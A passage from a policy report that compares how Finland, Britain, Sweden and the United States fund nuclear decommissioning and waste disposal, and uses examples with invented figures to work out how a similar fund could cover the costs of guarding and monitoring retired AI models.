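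Much of the increase came in jumps. For example, the estimate rose from £18.1 billion to £22.4 billion in 2013–14 and then hardly moved for five years. This may be because EDF has to revalue the liabilities thoroughly about every five years and makes only minor updates in between. A fund may therefore look healthy between thorough reviews only because the estimate doesn't yet include higher costs.

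The National Audit Office gives several reasons why nuclear cost estimates tend to rise. Costs are hard to predict decades ahead, few countries have much experience of decommissioning, and engineers learn more about a site as plans become detailed and work begins. Estimates have tended to rise as the work gets closer, when a station has the fewest years left to earn the extra money.

Delay also adds to the cost. EDF estimated that a closed station costs about £140 million a year to maintain while it still contains fuel, and £25–35 million a year once the fuel has gone. Removing the fuel from all seven stations could therefore cost between £3.1 billion and £8.0 billion, depending largely on how long it takes. When Dungeness B closed unexpectedly early because of a fault in its reactor core, the likely extra cost to the fund was between £0.5 billion and £1.0 billion.

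By March 2021 the fund had assets of £14.8 billion against the estimate of £23.5 billion. Station operators had contributed only £1.4 billion. Most of the rest came from the sale of the stake in British Energy and a government payment of £5.1 billion in 2020. The fund then asked for another £5.6 billion, and the government's payments came to £10.7 billion in two years.

Rising cost estimates were only part of the reason for these taxpayer payments, so better estimates alone would not have prevented them. The 2020 payment followed an increase of more than £2 billion in the estimate, but also years of poor returns. About 80% of the fund's assets were in a government account that earned around 0.1% a year for most of the period, and the fund missed its overall target for returns seven years in a row. The second request was mainly due to a rise in corporation tax.

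The trustees did not regard the £8.7 billion gap as a shortfall in itself, because they relied on discounting. EDF's plan removes the fuel and outer buildings, then leaves each reactor sealed for 70 to 85 years while its radioactivity declines, and the trustees expected the investments to grow during that time. Under Finland's rules, the British operators would have had to cover the gap with payments and collateral while their stations were still earning money.

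Britain also gave EDF little reason to keep costs down. EDF drew up the estimates, a specialist public team checked them, and the fund reimbursed EDF for qualifying work. A government review in 2015 found that officials could decide whether a cost qualified but could not question the merits of the plan behind it. Under new agreements signed in 2021, EDF can gain or lose up to £100 million depending on how well it removes the fuel. The state then takes over the stations one at a time, starting with Hunterston B in April 2026, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Hunterston B becomes first UK AGR Site to transfer to Government* (2026).

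Parliament's Public Accounts Committee thought the 2009 sale had put a disproportionate share of the risk on taxpayers, according to World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee reviews AGR decommissioning funding*. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund could do little about this because it pays the bills without directly controlling the costs, as its *Annual report and accounts 2025* acknowledges.

The government has since moved away from saving in advance. It announced in the 2025 Budget that the fund's liabilities "will no longer be pre-funded", according to a passage quoted in a document from the trade union Prospect. The Public Accounts Committee raised this with two government departments in July 2026, in its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury and the Permanent Secretary*. But the fund has not closed, and in September it gave the investment firm Brookfield an initial $1 billion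 to manage, according to IPE's *UK Nuclear Liabilities Fund selects Brookfield to manage initial $1bn* (2026).

Finland's cost estimates have not changed as dramatically as Britain's. The companies submitted their latest estimates in June 2025, and Fortum found that these made no significant difference to its finances. Finnish engineers also know much more about what a repository costs now that they have nearly finished building one. But Finland has yet to dismantle a power reactor, and Britain's estimates tended to rise as the work approached.

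Finnish and British nuclear companies have opposite incentives when they estimate costs. A Finnish company has to pay more when its estimate rises, so it has a reason to estimate low, and the ministry has to be able to detect this. In Britain, EDF had little to lose from a high estimate because the fund reimbursed its costs and the government backed the fund. An AI fund on the Finnish model would also give companies a reason to estimate low, and its regulator would know far less about the work than they do.

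### What an AI estimate would need first

An AI regulator could not copy the Finnish procedure today, because it would have no approved plan to price. Some developers publish policies on retiring their models, but no authority approves these policies, and they leave out most of what an estimator would need. A proper retirement plan would list every known copy of the weights. It would specify how long the developer will keep them, how well it will protect them, which records it will preserve and when it will delete the rest.

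The second thing missing is a record of past costs. The documents that the EU's AI Act requires cover how a model works and how the developer tested it, but not how much the developer spends on looking after it. A developer's security team also protects many models and the company's other assets at once, so its accounts may not show what it costs to protect one old model. Commercial AI models are also too new for anyone to have guarded a retired one for 30 years.

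Regulators would also need staff who can judge whether a cost estimate is realistic. The EU's AI Office can ask developers for technical information, but none of the AI laws discussed earlier makes a regulator responsible for checking what work after release should cost. A useful first step would be to require developers to report these costs for a few years before any fund charges them. The regulator could then compare companies and ask why one expected to spend a tenth as much as another on the same task.

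Finland's list of costs would apply fairly well to AI developers. Radioactive equipment still in use corresponds to copies of the weights on working servers, which someone will eventually have to find and wipe. The cost of running an organisation would cover the engineers and secure premises that a successor operator would need. The cost of supervision would cover inspectors who confirm that the copies have been deleted.

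The Finnish assumption that dismantling starts next year would be just as useful. For AI, it would mean estimating costs as if the developer went out of business at the end of the year. This would change the estimate most for guarding the weights, which might cost a working company an extra $500,000 a year but cost a successor operator with its own secure site $5 million a year (both figures are invented). The fund exists for the case where the developer is gone, so the estimate should use the successor's figure. If the developer leaves several models, one site could hold them all, so the estimate should count the site only once.

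### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a developer has just retired a model that other companies still run on their own servers, and its remaining obligations cost 20 million dollars a year, in today's prices, for 30 years. Of this, 12 million goes on monitoring and handling incidents, 5 million on guarding the weights, 2 million on records and administration, and 1 million on official supervision. These amounts are invented to illustrate the method, and real ones could be many times higher or lower.

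The example leaves out the cost of storing the weights because it is so small. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If storage cost 25 dollars per terabyte a month, storing ten copies would cost 6,000 dollars a year.

Under the Finnish method, the assessed liability is 30 years at 20 million dollars a year, or 600 million dollars, before any allowance for uncertainty. At a real discount rate of 2%, with each year's costs falling at the end of the year, it is about 448 million. The table shows the liability if the work lasts only 10 years, or if monitoring costs fall by half every three years while the other costs stay the same.

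| Invented case | Undiscounted (million dollars) | Discounted at 2% (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years, constant costs | 600 | 448 |
| 30 years, monitoring costs halve every three years | 312 | 245 |
| 10 years, constant costs | 200 | 180 |
| 10 years, monitoring costs halve every three years | 145 | 132 |

The discount rate matters less here than the other two assumptions. Discounting at 2% reduces the 30-year figure by 152 million dollars, and discounting at 4% would reduce it by 254 million. Cheaper monitoring reduces it by 288 million, and a shorter duration by 400 million. If most duties that a fund could pay for end within about 10 years, discounting changes the bill by only a tenth. An AI fund could follow Finland and leave discounting out, which would avoid disputes about returns.

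Duration is harder to estimate. Suppose the regulator thinks the work is equally likely to last 10 years, costing 200 million dollars, or 30 years, costing 600 million. The average is 400 million, but a reserve of that size would be 200 million short if the work lasted 30 years. Under Finland's rule that uncertainty must raise the figure, the regulator should ask for more than 400 million. Asking for 600 million would cover either case, but there is a 50% chance that 400 million of it would be tied up unnecessarily. The Finnish Act does not set an exact margin, so an AI regulator would have to choose one and defend it.

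Developers should not get credit in advance for cheaper monitoring, although it may well become cheaper as software does more of the checking. Someone will still have to investigate the serious cases, and guarding the weights could become more expensive as attackers get better tools. Finland requires reliable cost data, which suggests assuming constant costs at first and reducing the estimate once the savings are real. In the example, if monitoring costs 6 million dollars a year instead of 12 million by the first three-yearly review, the estimate for the remaining 27 years would drop from 540 million to 378 million, and the developer could get the difference back.

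Estimates can also be too low, as Britain's was for its reactors. If the estimate for this model rose by the same proportion as Britain's did in 16 years, it would go from 600 million dollars to about 1.1 billion. Most AI developers are young companies, and one that had already retired the model might have no income left from it to cover the increase. That is a good reason to include a generous margin at the start, when the developer can pay, and to return the money later if the work costs less than expected.

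Three years between reviews would probably be too long for AI, because some models enter and leave service in less time. Yearly reviews, which Finland already requires at the beginning and end of a company's obligations, would suit AI better. Events such as a theft of the weights, a transfer of the model to another company or a decision to publish it should also prompt an immediate revision.

Postponing a model's deletion should also lead to a new estimate, as a substantial delay does under the Finnish approach. Otherwise, a developer could keep its estimate low by promising to delete a model in ten years, then putting off the date by a year every year. In the example, each extra year would add 20 million dollars to the assessed liability, so the developer would have to decide whether the old model was worth keeping at that price.

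## Setting the charge: a yearly top-up or a levy on each unit

Once the economy ministry has confirmed what a Finnish nuclear company's remaining work will cost, the waste fund calculates how much the company must pay that year. The calculation does not include electricity sales, so a company may have to pay in a year when its reactors stand idle, or get money back in a year when they run at full power. The payment is still easy to mistake for a levy on electricity, because the companies earn the money by selling electricity and World Nuclear News' *Finnish waste fund continues to grow* put the charges at about 10% of the cost of producing nuclear power in the early 2010s.

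### How Finland works out the top-up

The calculation uses two figures. The fund target is the amount a company must hold in the fund in a given year. Under the Act that Eduskunta passed in 2026, it normally equals the company's assessed liability for the previous year. The fund holding is what the company actually has there, including its share of the fund's investment profits and losses. The company pays the difference:

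top-up charge = fund target − fund holding

Suppose a company's target for 2028 is 1,000 million euros and it holds 960 million. It must pay 40 million by the end of March. If the fund's investments had earned the company another 15 million euros in 2027, it would have to pay only 25 million.

When the holding is larger than the target, the fund owes the company money. Say the company finishes some disposal work during 2028, so its target for 2029 drops to 950 million euros, while investment profits lift its holding to 1,030 million. The surplus is 80 million. The fund can keep 3% of the target, or 28.5 million, as a buffer against investment losses. It must return the other 51.5 million by the first working day of April.

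This formula would give a new plant a very large first bill. Somebody has to dismantle a reactor even if it runs for only a year, so much of the liability exists almost from the start. The Act therefore lets a new plant's target start at a fraction of the liability and rise gradually. The company applies for a build-up period of up to 40 years, and the target must reach the full liability well before the plant's expected closure.

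During the build-up, collateral covers the money that is not yet in the fund. It has to be worth 110% of the company's assessed liability, minus the fund target:

collateral = 1.1 × assessed liability − fund target

Suppose a new plant has a liability of 1,000 million euros and its target rises evenly over 40 years. After ten years the target is 250 million and the collateral is 850 million. After 40 years the target is 1,000 million and the collateral is 100 million. The fund and the collateral always total 1,100 million, but in the early years most of that is collateral, which is a promise to pay. The first collateral is due within a month of the operating licence taking effect, long before the operator has saved anything.

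If a company does not provide enough collateral, the ministry must order it to pay the missing amount into the fund in cash within a month. Under the same formula, a company needs more collateral while it spreads out a sudden cost increase.

Finland does charge some fees based on a plant's size, but they fund research. A company with a power reactor pays 480 euros a year per megawatt of thermal capacity (the heat the reactor can produce), up to a limit of 270,000 euros. It pays another 240 euros per megawatt with no limit, and a third fee of 0.07% of its assessed liability. A company with 3,000 megawatts of thermal capacity and a liability of 1 billion euros would pay about 1.7 million euros a year. Companies pay double the second and third fees for reactors that use a technology not common in Finland. The capacity fees are not levies on electricity, since a reactor's capacity is the same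 whether or not it is running.

### Sweden's fee on each kilowatt-hour

Sweden charges by the kilowatt-hour. Its fund also differs from Finland's in that it pays for the waste work as it happens. According to SKB's *Funding*, the fund finances most of the operations of SKB, the company through which Sweden's reactor owners manage their waste.

Every three years SKB estimates the remaining costs on the owners' behalf. Riksgälden, the Swedish National Debt Office, reviews the estimate and proposes a separate fee for each owner, and the government makes the final decision. Each owner is responsible only for its own costs.

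Riksgälden's *Kärnavfallsavgifter och säkerhetsbelopp* (2026), published for comment in June 2026, sets out the office's proposals for 2027–2029. It puts the discounted future costs of all four owners at SEK 109.1 billion, while the fund's investments were worth SEK 82.0 billion at the end of March. The fees therefore have to bring in about SEK 27 billion. For each owner with working reactors, the office spreads the shortfall over the electricity it expects those reactors to deliver before they close.

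It expects roughly 850 billion kilowatt-hours in total. Dividing SEK 27 billion by that gives about 3.2 öre per kilowatt-hour (an öre is a hundredth of a krona). The actual fees average more than this, mainly because money that arrives in the 2040s has less time to earn a return before the fund has to spend it.

Sweden's fee, like Finland's charge, is therefore meant to close a gap between costs and savings. The main difference is that the owner of an established Finnish plant has until the end of March to close the gap, while a Swedish owner has until its reactors stop running, which could be as late as 2045.

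| Owner | Proposed for 2025–2026, assuming reactors run for 50 years | In force for 2026, assuming 60 years | Proposed for 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsmark | 5.6 öre/kWh | 3.1 öre/kWh | 3.1 öre/kWh |
| Oskarshamn | 8.4 öre/kWh | 5.3 öre/kWh | 6.3 öre/kWh |
| Ringhals | 10.0 öre/kWh | 5.3 öre/kWh | 5.4 öre/kWh |
| Barsebäck | SEK 370 million a year | SEK 349 million a year | SEK 296 million a year |

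Barsebäck closed its two reactors in 1999 and 2005 and still owes money more than twenty years later. It pays a fixed yearly sum because it no longer produces electricity on which to charge a levy. Any levy on units sold needs a similar rule for companies that have stopped selling.

The fees depend heavily on how long the government assumes reactors will run. The 50-year figures in the table come from Riksgälden's analysis of the effects of a longer assumed life, *Konsekvensanalys av ändrat drifttidsantagande*. In December 2025 the government changed the assumption to 60 years, and the fees per kilowatt-hour for 2026 were between 37% and 47% below the 50-year figures. Barsebäck's fixed sum was only about 6% lower. Owners of working reactors got their reduction immediately, although the extra electricity is still a forecast.

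Swedish owners also have to provide two guarantees, which *Debt Office's proposed nuclear waste fees for 2024–2026* (Swedish National Debt Office, 2023) calls the credit risk amount and the risk margin. The credit risk amount is the expected cost of dealing with the waste that already exists, minus the owner's share of the fund. The risk margin covers the possibility that costs will be higher or investment returns lower than expected. The Debt Office simulates many possible paths for costs and returns, and sets the margin so that the money lasts to the end of the programme in 90% of them, even if the owner never pays another fee.

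For 2026 the two guarantees total about SEK 85 billion, slightly more than the fund itself. The reactor owners' parent companies provide them, according to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed*. Sweden can collect its fees slowly only because these companies have promised to cover the rest.

### Who bears the risk when output falls or costs rise

Oskarshamn's only working reactor stood idle for most of 2025, so the Swedish fund received less in fees than planned. Riksgälden now proposes raising Oskarshamn's fee by almost a fifth, citing the stoppage. The company will have to make up the lost money in later years, if the reactor keeps running. In Finland, a stoppage would not reduce what a company owes in March. The Finnish rule is harder on a company that has just lost much of its income, but safer for the public.

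A Finnish company also has to cover a higher cost estimate sooner. The estimate raises the next year's target, and the company has to pay unless the ministry lets it spread the increase. In Sweden the increase is added to the fee and collected gradually over the reactors' remaining lives. This gets harder as the reactors near the end of their lives, because there is less electricity left to charge the fee on. An extra SEK 10 billion adds about 1.2 öre per kilowatt-hour to the fee when 850 billion kilowatt-hours remain, but about 12 öre when only 85 billion remain.

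Such increases are common. SKB's estimate of the programme's total cost has risen by an average of 4.2% a year above inflation since 2001, much like the British estimate. The current estimate of SEK 257 billion is higher than the worst outcome SKB thought possible in 2008, though part of the rise comes from assuming that reactors run longer and produce more waste.

The Swedish government can also limit a fee increase by assuming the fund will earn more. In Riksgälden's breakdown of the proposed change to Oskarshamn's fee, the new cost estimate added 2.8 öre per kilowatt-hour and a new way of forecasting inflation added 0.7 öre, while market conditions since the last calculation took off 0.9 öre. A higher discount rate then took off another 1.6 öre, bringing the proposed fee to 6.3 öre instead of 7.9.

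The government had raised the discount rate when it gave the fund more freedom to buy company bonds and shares. Riskier investments may well earn more, so the higher rate is not unreasonable. But it lets the owners pay less now, before the fund has earned the higher return.

A per-unit fee also gives the payer a reason to forecast high sales, because a higher forecast lowers the fee. Riksgälden makes its own forecast of electricity production, which is lower than the one the reactor owners submitted. Finland avoids this problem for its established plants because the top-up charge doesn't require a sales forecast.

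In both Finland and Sweden, the owner pays as long as it stays in business. The public's exposure depends on how much money is already in the fund when an owner fails. Sweden still has about a quarter of its discounted costs to collect, so if an owner failed now, the state would need the parent companies to honour their guarantees.

### The two methods applied to an AI model

A comparison for AI has to use invented figures. In the earlier example, a model's remaining obligations would cost 600 million dollars over 30 years. Suppose the regulator made that estimate when the developer released the model, and expected customers to use 10^15 tokens (the short pieces of text by which developers measure and bill use) before the model is retired.

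Raising 600 million dollars from 10^15 tokens requires a levy of 60 cents per million tokens, or 20 cents if the obligations lasted only 10 years and cost 200 million dollars. If customers use only half as many tokens as expected, the 60-cent levy raises 300 million dollars, which is 300 million short. The obligations barely shrink, because someone still has to guard the same weights and keep the same records.

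The regulator could raise the levy partway through, as Sweden does. Suppose the model is due to serve for two years, and use in the first year is half the forecast. The levy has raised 150 million dollars instead of 300 million. If the regulator expects the second year to be equally weak, it would have to charge 1.80 dollars per million tokens to collect the remaining 450 million, because that year would supply only a quarter of the tokens forecast for the two years. Tripling the levy would probably drive away more customers and widen the shortfall.

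| Invented case | Raised by top-up charges (million dollars) | Raised by a levy of 60 cents per million tokens (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Use and costs as expected | 600 | 600 |
| Half the expected use | 600 | 300 |
| Twice the expected use | 600 | 1,200 |
| Expected use, but the estimate rises to 900 | 900 | 600 |

The figures for the top-up hold only if the developer can still pay and extra use does not add to the obligations. A developer whose model sells half as much as expected may well be in financial trouble. Requiring a top-up does not ensure that the developer can pay, but it does keep the full debt on the developer's account, where the regulator can see it and demand collateral.

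### What falling prices do to a fixed levy

Nuclear electricity stays roughly the same product for decades, but AI gets cheaper so quickly that a fixed levy on each unit could soon exceed the unit's price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, reaching 75% on a hard science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with a newer OpenAI model less than 18 months later.

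Suppose customers pay an average of 6 dollars per million tokens for the model in the example. The 60-cent levy is then 10% of the price, about the same share that Finland's charges once made up of nuclear production costs. If prices for the same ability fall 13-fold each year, a rival will charge 46 cents after one year, which is less than the older model's levy. After two years the rival will charge less than 4 cents, and the levy will be about 17 times that.

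The rival would have to pay a levy too, possibly at a different rate. If it had the same obligations and ten times the sales, its levy would be 6 cents per million tokens. Customers would then have even more reason to leave the older model, and the older model's levy would never raise the expected amount.

These figures are a simplification, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of reaching a given test score. Part of the fall may come from models needing fewer tokens to answer a question, so the price per token may fall less than 13-fold. They also warn that such tests are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI in practice. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold two years later.

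Estimates of how fast prices fall also vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. So a regulator could not cut the levy by a standard percentage each year and expect it to stay in proportion to prices.

Sweden's three-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would fall about 2,200-fold between reviews. Even a regulator that reset the levy every quarter would have to forecast each model's remaining sales, including how soon a better model would replace it. Most developers probably cannot make that forecast reliably for their own models.

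### What a levy could be charged on

Tokens are the closest equivalent to kilowatt-hours, and developers already count them for billing. But different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a developer could reduce its levy by using longer tokens. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the tokens a model produces while reasoning, which the customer may never see. If other companies host the model, they would have to report their own counts.

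Customers would probably bear most of a token levy through higher prices, as long as competing developers paid a similar levy. Using an open-weight model on a customer's own computer would incur no charge, because nobody can count the tokens. A levy could therefore push some customers towards models that are harder to monitor. Charging the cloud companies that host open-weight models would reduce this problem, but would make them pay for someone else's obligations.

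A regulator can measure the computing power used to train a model before its release, and the EU's AI Act already uses this measure to decide which models face its strictest rules. A levy on training would also reach open-weight models. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, show how a developer can make a model look cheaper to develop than it was. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under 6 million dollars for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of an earlier, stronger model that DeepSeek had used to help train V3.

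Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project's technical work, including abandoned versions and the training of any "teacher" model, and require itemised reports that officials can audit. They would exempt free resources from other developers, but suggest counting anything the developer itself had openly released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then leave its cost out of the count. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so developers have no reason to skip it.

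Those rules are for thresholds, where a developer gains from hiding computation only if doing so brings its total below the threshold. With a levy, every developer would gain from every unit it hid. A developer could also save money by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a computer, without improving safety. Computing power is also a poor measure of a developer's remaining obligations. A company might use a great deal of it to train a model and then delete every copy, leaving very few obligations to fund.

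A levy set as a percentage of revenue would work better when prices fall, since the charge could never exceed what the customer paid. Auditors already check companies' revenue, but it is hard to decide how much of it comes from a particular model. A company may include AI in an office software subscription, give it away inside a search engine or sell it through a subsidiary in another country. Customers and shareholders would share the cost, in proportions that depend on competition.

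A revenue levy also raises too little when the fund most needs the money. If a price war cuts a developer's sales from $6 billion to $3 billion, a 10% levy raises $300 million instead of $600 million, while the developer's obligations stay the same. An open-weight model may bring its developer no direct revenue, so the charge would be zero for the models that are hardest to control.

A fixed sum for each model released fits the obligations better than a charge based on sales, because the cost of guarding weights or keeping records depends little on how much the model sells. It also works for open weights if the developer pays before publishing them. After publication, the regulator has little control over the model and the developer may have no income from it.

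The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a new model. Developers often release several versions that differ only by a little extra training, and Casper and colleagues note that policymakers may prefer to regulate whole families of models for this reason. If the charge were 50 million dollars for each new model, developers would probably call many of their new models updates. They would have a reason to keep adding models to the same family indefinitely if one payment covered the whole family.

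A flat sum would also hit small developers hardest, because they have fewer sales to spread it over. Sweden faces a similar problem with new reactors. Riksgälden's *Delredovisning av uppdrag att utreda finansiering av kärnavfall från nya reaktorer* concludes that fees and guarantees under the present rules could hinder their construction, since their owners would have to share the high fixed costs of new repositories and transport systems. An AI regulator could exempt models below a certain level of capability, but a capable model from a small company still needs guarding.

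Unlike these bases, the Finnish method measures the obligations directly, so it would suit AI better despite the work of estimating each model's liability. The regulator could still use the other measures to check those estimates. For instance, it could ask why a developer with ten times as many users as a competitor expects to spend half as much on investigating incidents.

Finland's research fees would also be worth copying. At the Finnish rate of 0.07%, a developer with an assessed liability of 600 million dollars would pay 420,000 dollars a year. Several such payments could fund research on what monitoring and secure storage should cost. Regulators would need that research to judge developers' estimates.

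A government might want to tax tokens or computing power for another purpose, such as helping people who lose their jobs to AI. It could then set the rate to raise however much it wanted. Such a tax would secure developers' obligations only if the law reserved enough of the proceeds to meet them.

### How quickly a developer would have to pay

Finland's 40-year build-up period makes sense for a reactor that sells electricity for 50 years or more, but some AI models last only a year or two. If a developer built up a fund of 600 million dollars evenly over 40 years, its target after two years would be only 30 million. The Finnish formula would also require 630 million dollars of collateral, so a guarantor would carry almost the entire risk.

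The Finnish rule would not allow this, because the target has to reach the full liability before the plant's expected closure. For a model likely to serve for two years, an equivalent rule might allow 18 months to reach the full amount. The developer would then pay 100 million dollars a quarter for six quarters, leaving six months to spare in case it retired the model early.

Yearly payments would be too infrequent for AI models. Finland uses each year's liability as the fund's target for the following year, and the company pays by the end of March. On that schedule, a model released in January 2027 would not lead to a payment until March 2028, by which time its developer might have retired it. Quarterly payments would shorten the delay, and collateral held from the day of release would cover the period before the first payment.

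A developer with several models would not always have to pay the full cost of each new one. Suppose it retires one model a year, and each leaves ten years of work costing 20 million dollars a year. For simplicity, assume that it pays in full at each retirement and that the fund earns nothing. It pays 200 million dollars for the first model. A year later it has finished 20 million dollars' worth of work on that model, so it needs to add only 180 million for the second. The charge falls by 20 million each year and reaches zero in the eleventh, when the fund holds 1,100 million.

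From then on, the work the developer completes each year reduces its liability by as much as the newly retired model adds. It still pays for 200 million dollars of work a year out of its ordinary income. If the developer fails, the fund has enough to finish the work on all its old models, as long as the estimates are right. If it releases models faster or neglects the old ones, its charge rises again.

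Open-weight models need a different schedule, because the developer cannot withdraw them after release if it misses a later payment. The fairest arrangement is probably a single payment before release that covers a fixed period of public monitoring. At the example's rate of 12 million dollars a year, five years would cost 60 million. That would be a serious burden for a university or a small company, so the regulator would have to limit the requirement to models capable enough to justify the monitoring.

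For closed models, most of the burden in the first months would fall on whoever provides the collateral. Finland asks for collateral worth 110% of the liability. For the model in the example, that would be 660 million dollars before the developer had paid anything into the fund. A large technology company could probably arrange that, but a start-up might find no bank willing to guarantee it. Under the Finnish rule, the start-up would then have a month to pay the whole amount in cash.

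## Keeping the money out of reach of companies, creditors and the state

The money has to stay ring-fenced until the work it is meant to fund is done, which may take decades. Finland keeps its nuclear waste money in a fund outside the state budget, with detailed rules on withdrawals. The United States collected far more money for nuclear waste but kept it inside the federal budget, and the waste programme has been largely unable to spend it.

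### A separate holding for each company

Under the Act that Eduskunta passed in 2026, each company has its own holding in Finland's fund. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi ydinenergialain sekä Finanssivalvonnasta annetun lain* (2020), a bill to reform the fund, puts the holdings at the end of 2019 at about 1,514 million euros for TVO, 1,186 million for Fortum and 24 million for VTT. A company's payments raise only its own holding. If one company takes over another's waste duties, money moves between their holdings to match. If the state has to take over a company's waste, it can spend the company's money only on that waste.

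The separation is weaker when the fund's investments lose money. The fund shares its yearly profit or loss, including any losses on loans, among the companies in proportion to their holdings. Some of these loans go to the companies themselves. If Fortum had defaulted on such a loan in 2019 and left the fund with a net loss of 100 million euros, TVO would have borne about 56 million of it, because it had the largest holding, even though it does not pay for Fortum's waste. TVO would then have had to top up its holding.

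### The state's own access to the fund

The Finnish state can still borrow some of the money. The Act makes at least 20% of the reserve available to the state. The fund can invest this share in Finnish government bonds, or the state can move it to the treasury for a fixed period through the state budget. The state must then set aside money in each year's budget to repay whatever falls due, with interest at the rate the companies pay on their own loans.

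By 2020 the state had not moved any money from the fund to the treasury for more than 20 years. It had not borrowed from the fund since 2013, mostly because the loans had become expensive. From 2014 the fund added half a percentage point to its interest rate, and from 2017 it would not lend below 0%, while investors were willing to lend to Finland at negative rates.

The Finnish government kept both options in case of a financial crisis or other emergency. It also argued that the state deserves some benefit from the fund because the state carries part of the risk of nuclear power. That may be fair, but these options are most dangerous in a crisis, when a state is most tempted to postpone repayment.

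### What a bankrupt company's creditors could claim

The chapters of the Act that govern the fund contain no rule on the creditors of a bankrupt company. They describe a company's holding as the company's own assets, which might support a creditor's claim to the money.

In practice the holding is hard to reach, because the fund returns money to the company only when the holding is larger than the law requires. Creditors can't normally claim more than the company itself could, so they would presumably get only the surplus. If the state takes over the waste and finishes managing it for less than expected, the fund has to return the remainder to the company, and creditors could probably claim that too. General bankruptcy law may add to these rules.

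An AI law should state explicitly that the reserve is not part of a bankrupt developer's estate and that payments into it are final. Otherwise, the estate might be able to reclaim a failing developer's last payment into the reserve. American bankruptcy law, for example, often allows a bankrupt company's estate to recover payments that the company made to particular creditors in the 90 days before it filed.

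Even then, if a developer failed, the incentive to delete its models for a refund would pass to its creditors. If the developer's holding were 600 million dollars and deleting the models at once would cost 50 million, the creditors would press for deletion to recover the difference. The regulator or the successor operator should make the decision instead.

### Who runs the Finnish fund

The fund is outside the budget but not independent of the government. Its managing director and staff are officials of the economy ministry, and the fund reimburses the ministry for their cost. The ministry can issue general instructions on the fund's administration, finances and investments. It also approves the fund's accounts and yearly budget, as parliament does for most public spending.

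The government appoints the board for three years at a time. The board has a chair, a vice-chair and up to five other members, of whom the economy ministry and the finance ministry each propose one. It decides how to invest the money and approves loans. Its members face the same criminal liability as public officials, and the economy ministry can remove them. The Act lists no grounds for removal, so a board that refused a minister's request would have little protection.

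The Financial Supervisory Authority, which also supervises Finland's banks, provides some checks from outside the ministry. It gives an opinion on whether board candidates know enough about investment and risk, and it can issue rules on how the fund invests and manages its risks. The 2020 bill proposed that the authority oversee the fund's investments, with the fund covering the cost.

Two auditors examine the accounts, one of them qualified in public-sector auditing. According to the government's notes on the 2026 Act, published by Eduskunta, the ministry must ask the companies to suggest the other auditor but can choose somebody else. The auditors also check that the fund has calculated each company's holding correctly. They must report any serious problem to the companies as well as to the board and the ministry, so the companies should hear about it even if the ministry would prefer to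 keep it quiet.

The companies have no reserved seats on the board. They can have up to three of the eight seats on an investment advisory committee, which has no power over the money.

The power companies have had more influence over the rules. According to the government's notes, Finland extended the maximum build-up period for a new plant's fund target from 25 to 40 years at the end of 2017 on the companies' initiative. The companies also asked for the investment reform in the 2020 bill and sat on the working group that prepared it. Neither change was necessarily wrong, but both show that payers kept off the board can still shape the fund. An AI developer would probably find it easier to lobby for a longer payment period than to take money out of its account.

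Finland's rules on personal interests would be easy to copy. Board members, the managing director and the auditors have to declare their shares in companies traded in Finland, and anyone can obtain an extract from the register. Officials of an AI fund would see confidential estimates of what developers' models cost to look after, so they should at least have to declare any shares in those developers and in those companies' main suppliers and investors.

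### How America's waste money became unavailable

Congress created the American Nuclear Waste Fund in 1982. Utilities signed contracts with the Energy Department to pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. That came to 10 dollars a year for a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity. In return, the department agreed to start taking away the utilities' spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

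The American government took the money and also took on the job of disposing of the waste. Once a utility had paid, the rest depended on the government. In Finland, a company has to make progress on disposing of its own waste to get its money back.

In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for a repository. Nevada fought the project for decades. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. The United States still has no working repository for commercial spent fuel.

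Meanwhile, the fee was bringing in about 750 million dollars a year. The money was well protected in law, because the department could spend it only on disposing of nuclear waste. But Congress had to approve the spending each year, and the budget rules discouraged it from doing so.

The utilities' fees reduced the federal deficit as soon as they arrived, and leaving them in the fund made the deficit look smaller. Spending on the repository, however, counted against the same limits as other government programmes. If lawmakers wanted to spend 500 million dollars of the fees on Yucca Mountain, they had to make room under those limits, perhaps by cutting something else.

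The fund holds its balance in Treasury securities, which are promises by one part of the government to pay another. The Treasury has to tax, borrow or cut other spending to redeem them. The securities earn interest, so the balance kept growing even without new fees and had passed $40 billion by the early 2020s.

The US nuclear waste fee ended because the government could not justify the amount. The Energy Secretary had to review each year whether the fee was too high or too low to cover the cost of disposal. After abandoning Yucca Mountain, the department had no project to price, and its assessment ranged from a shortfall of 2 trillion dollars to a surplus of 4.9 trillion. State regulators and the nuclear industry challenged this in court. In November 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that such a wide range was useless and ordered the department to propose a zero fee to Congress,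 which took effect in May 2014. Finland's requirement that every cost estimate follow an approved waste plan would have exposed the problem much earlier.

The utilities also sued because the government had missed its 1998 deadline, and courts awarded them the cost of continuing to store the fuel. By 2021 these damages had reached about $9 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The government expected to owe tens of billions more. The office counted about 86,000 metric tons of commercial spent fuel at 75 sites.

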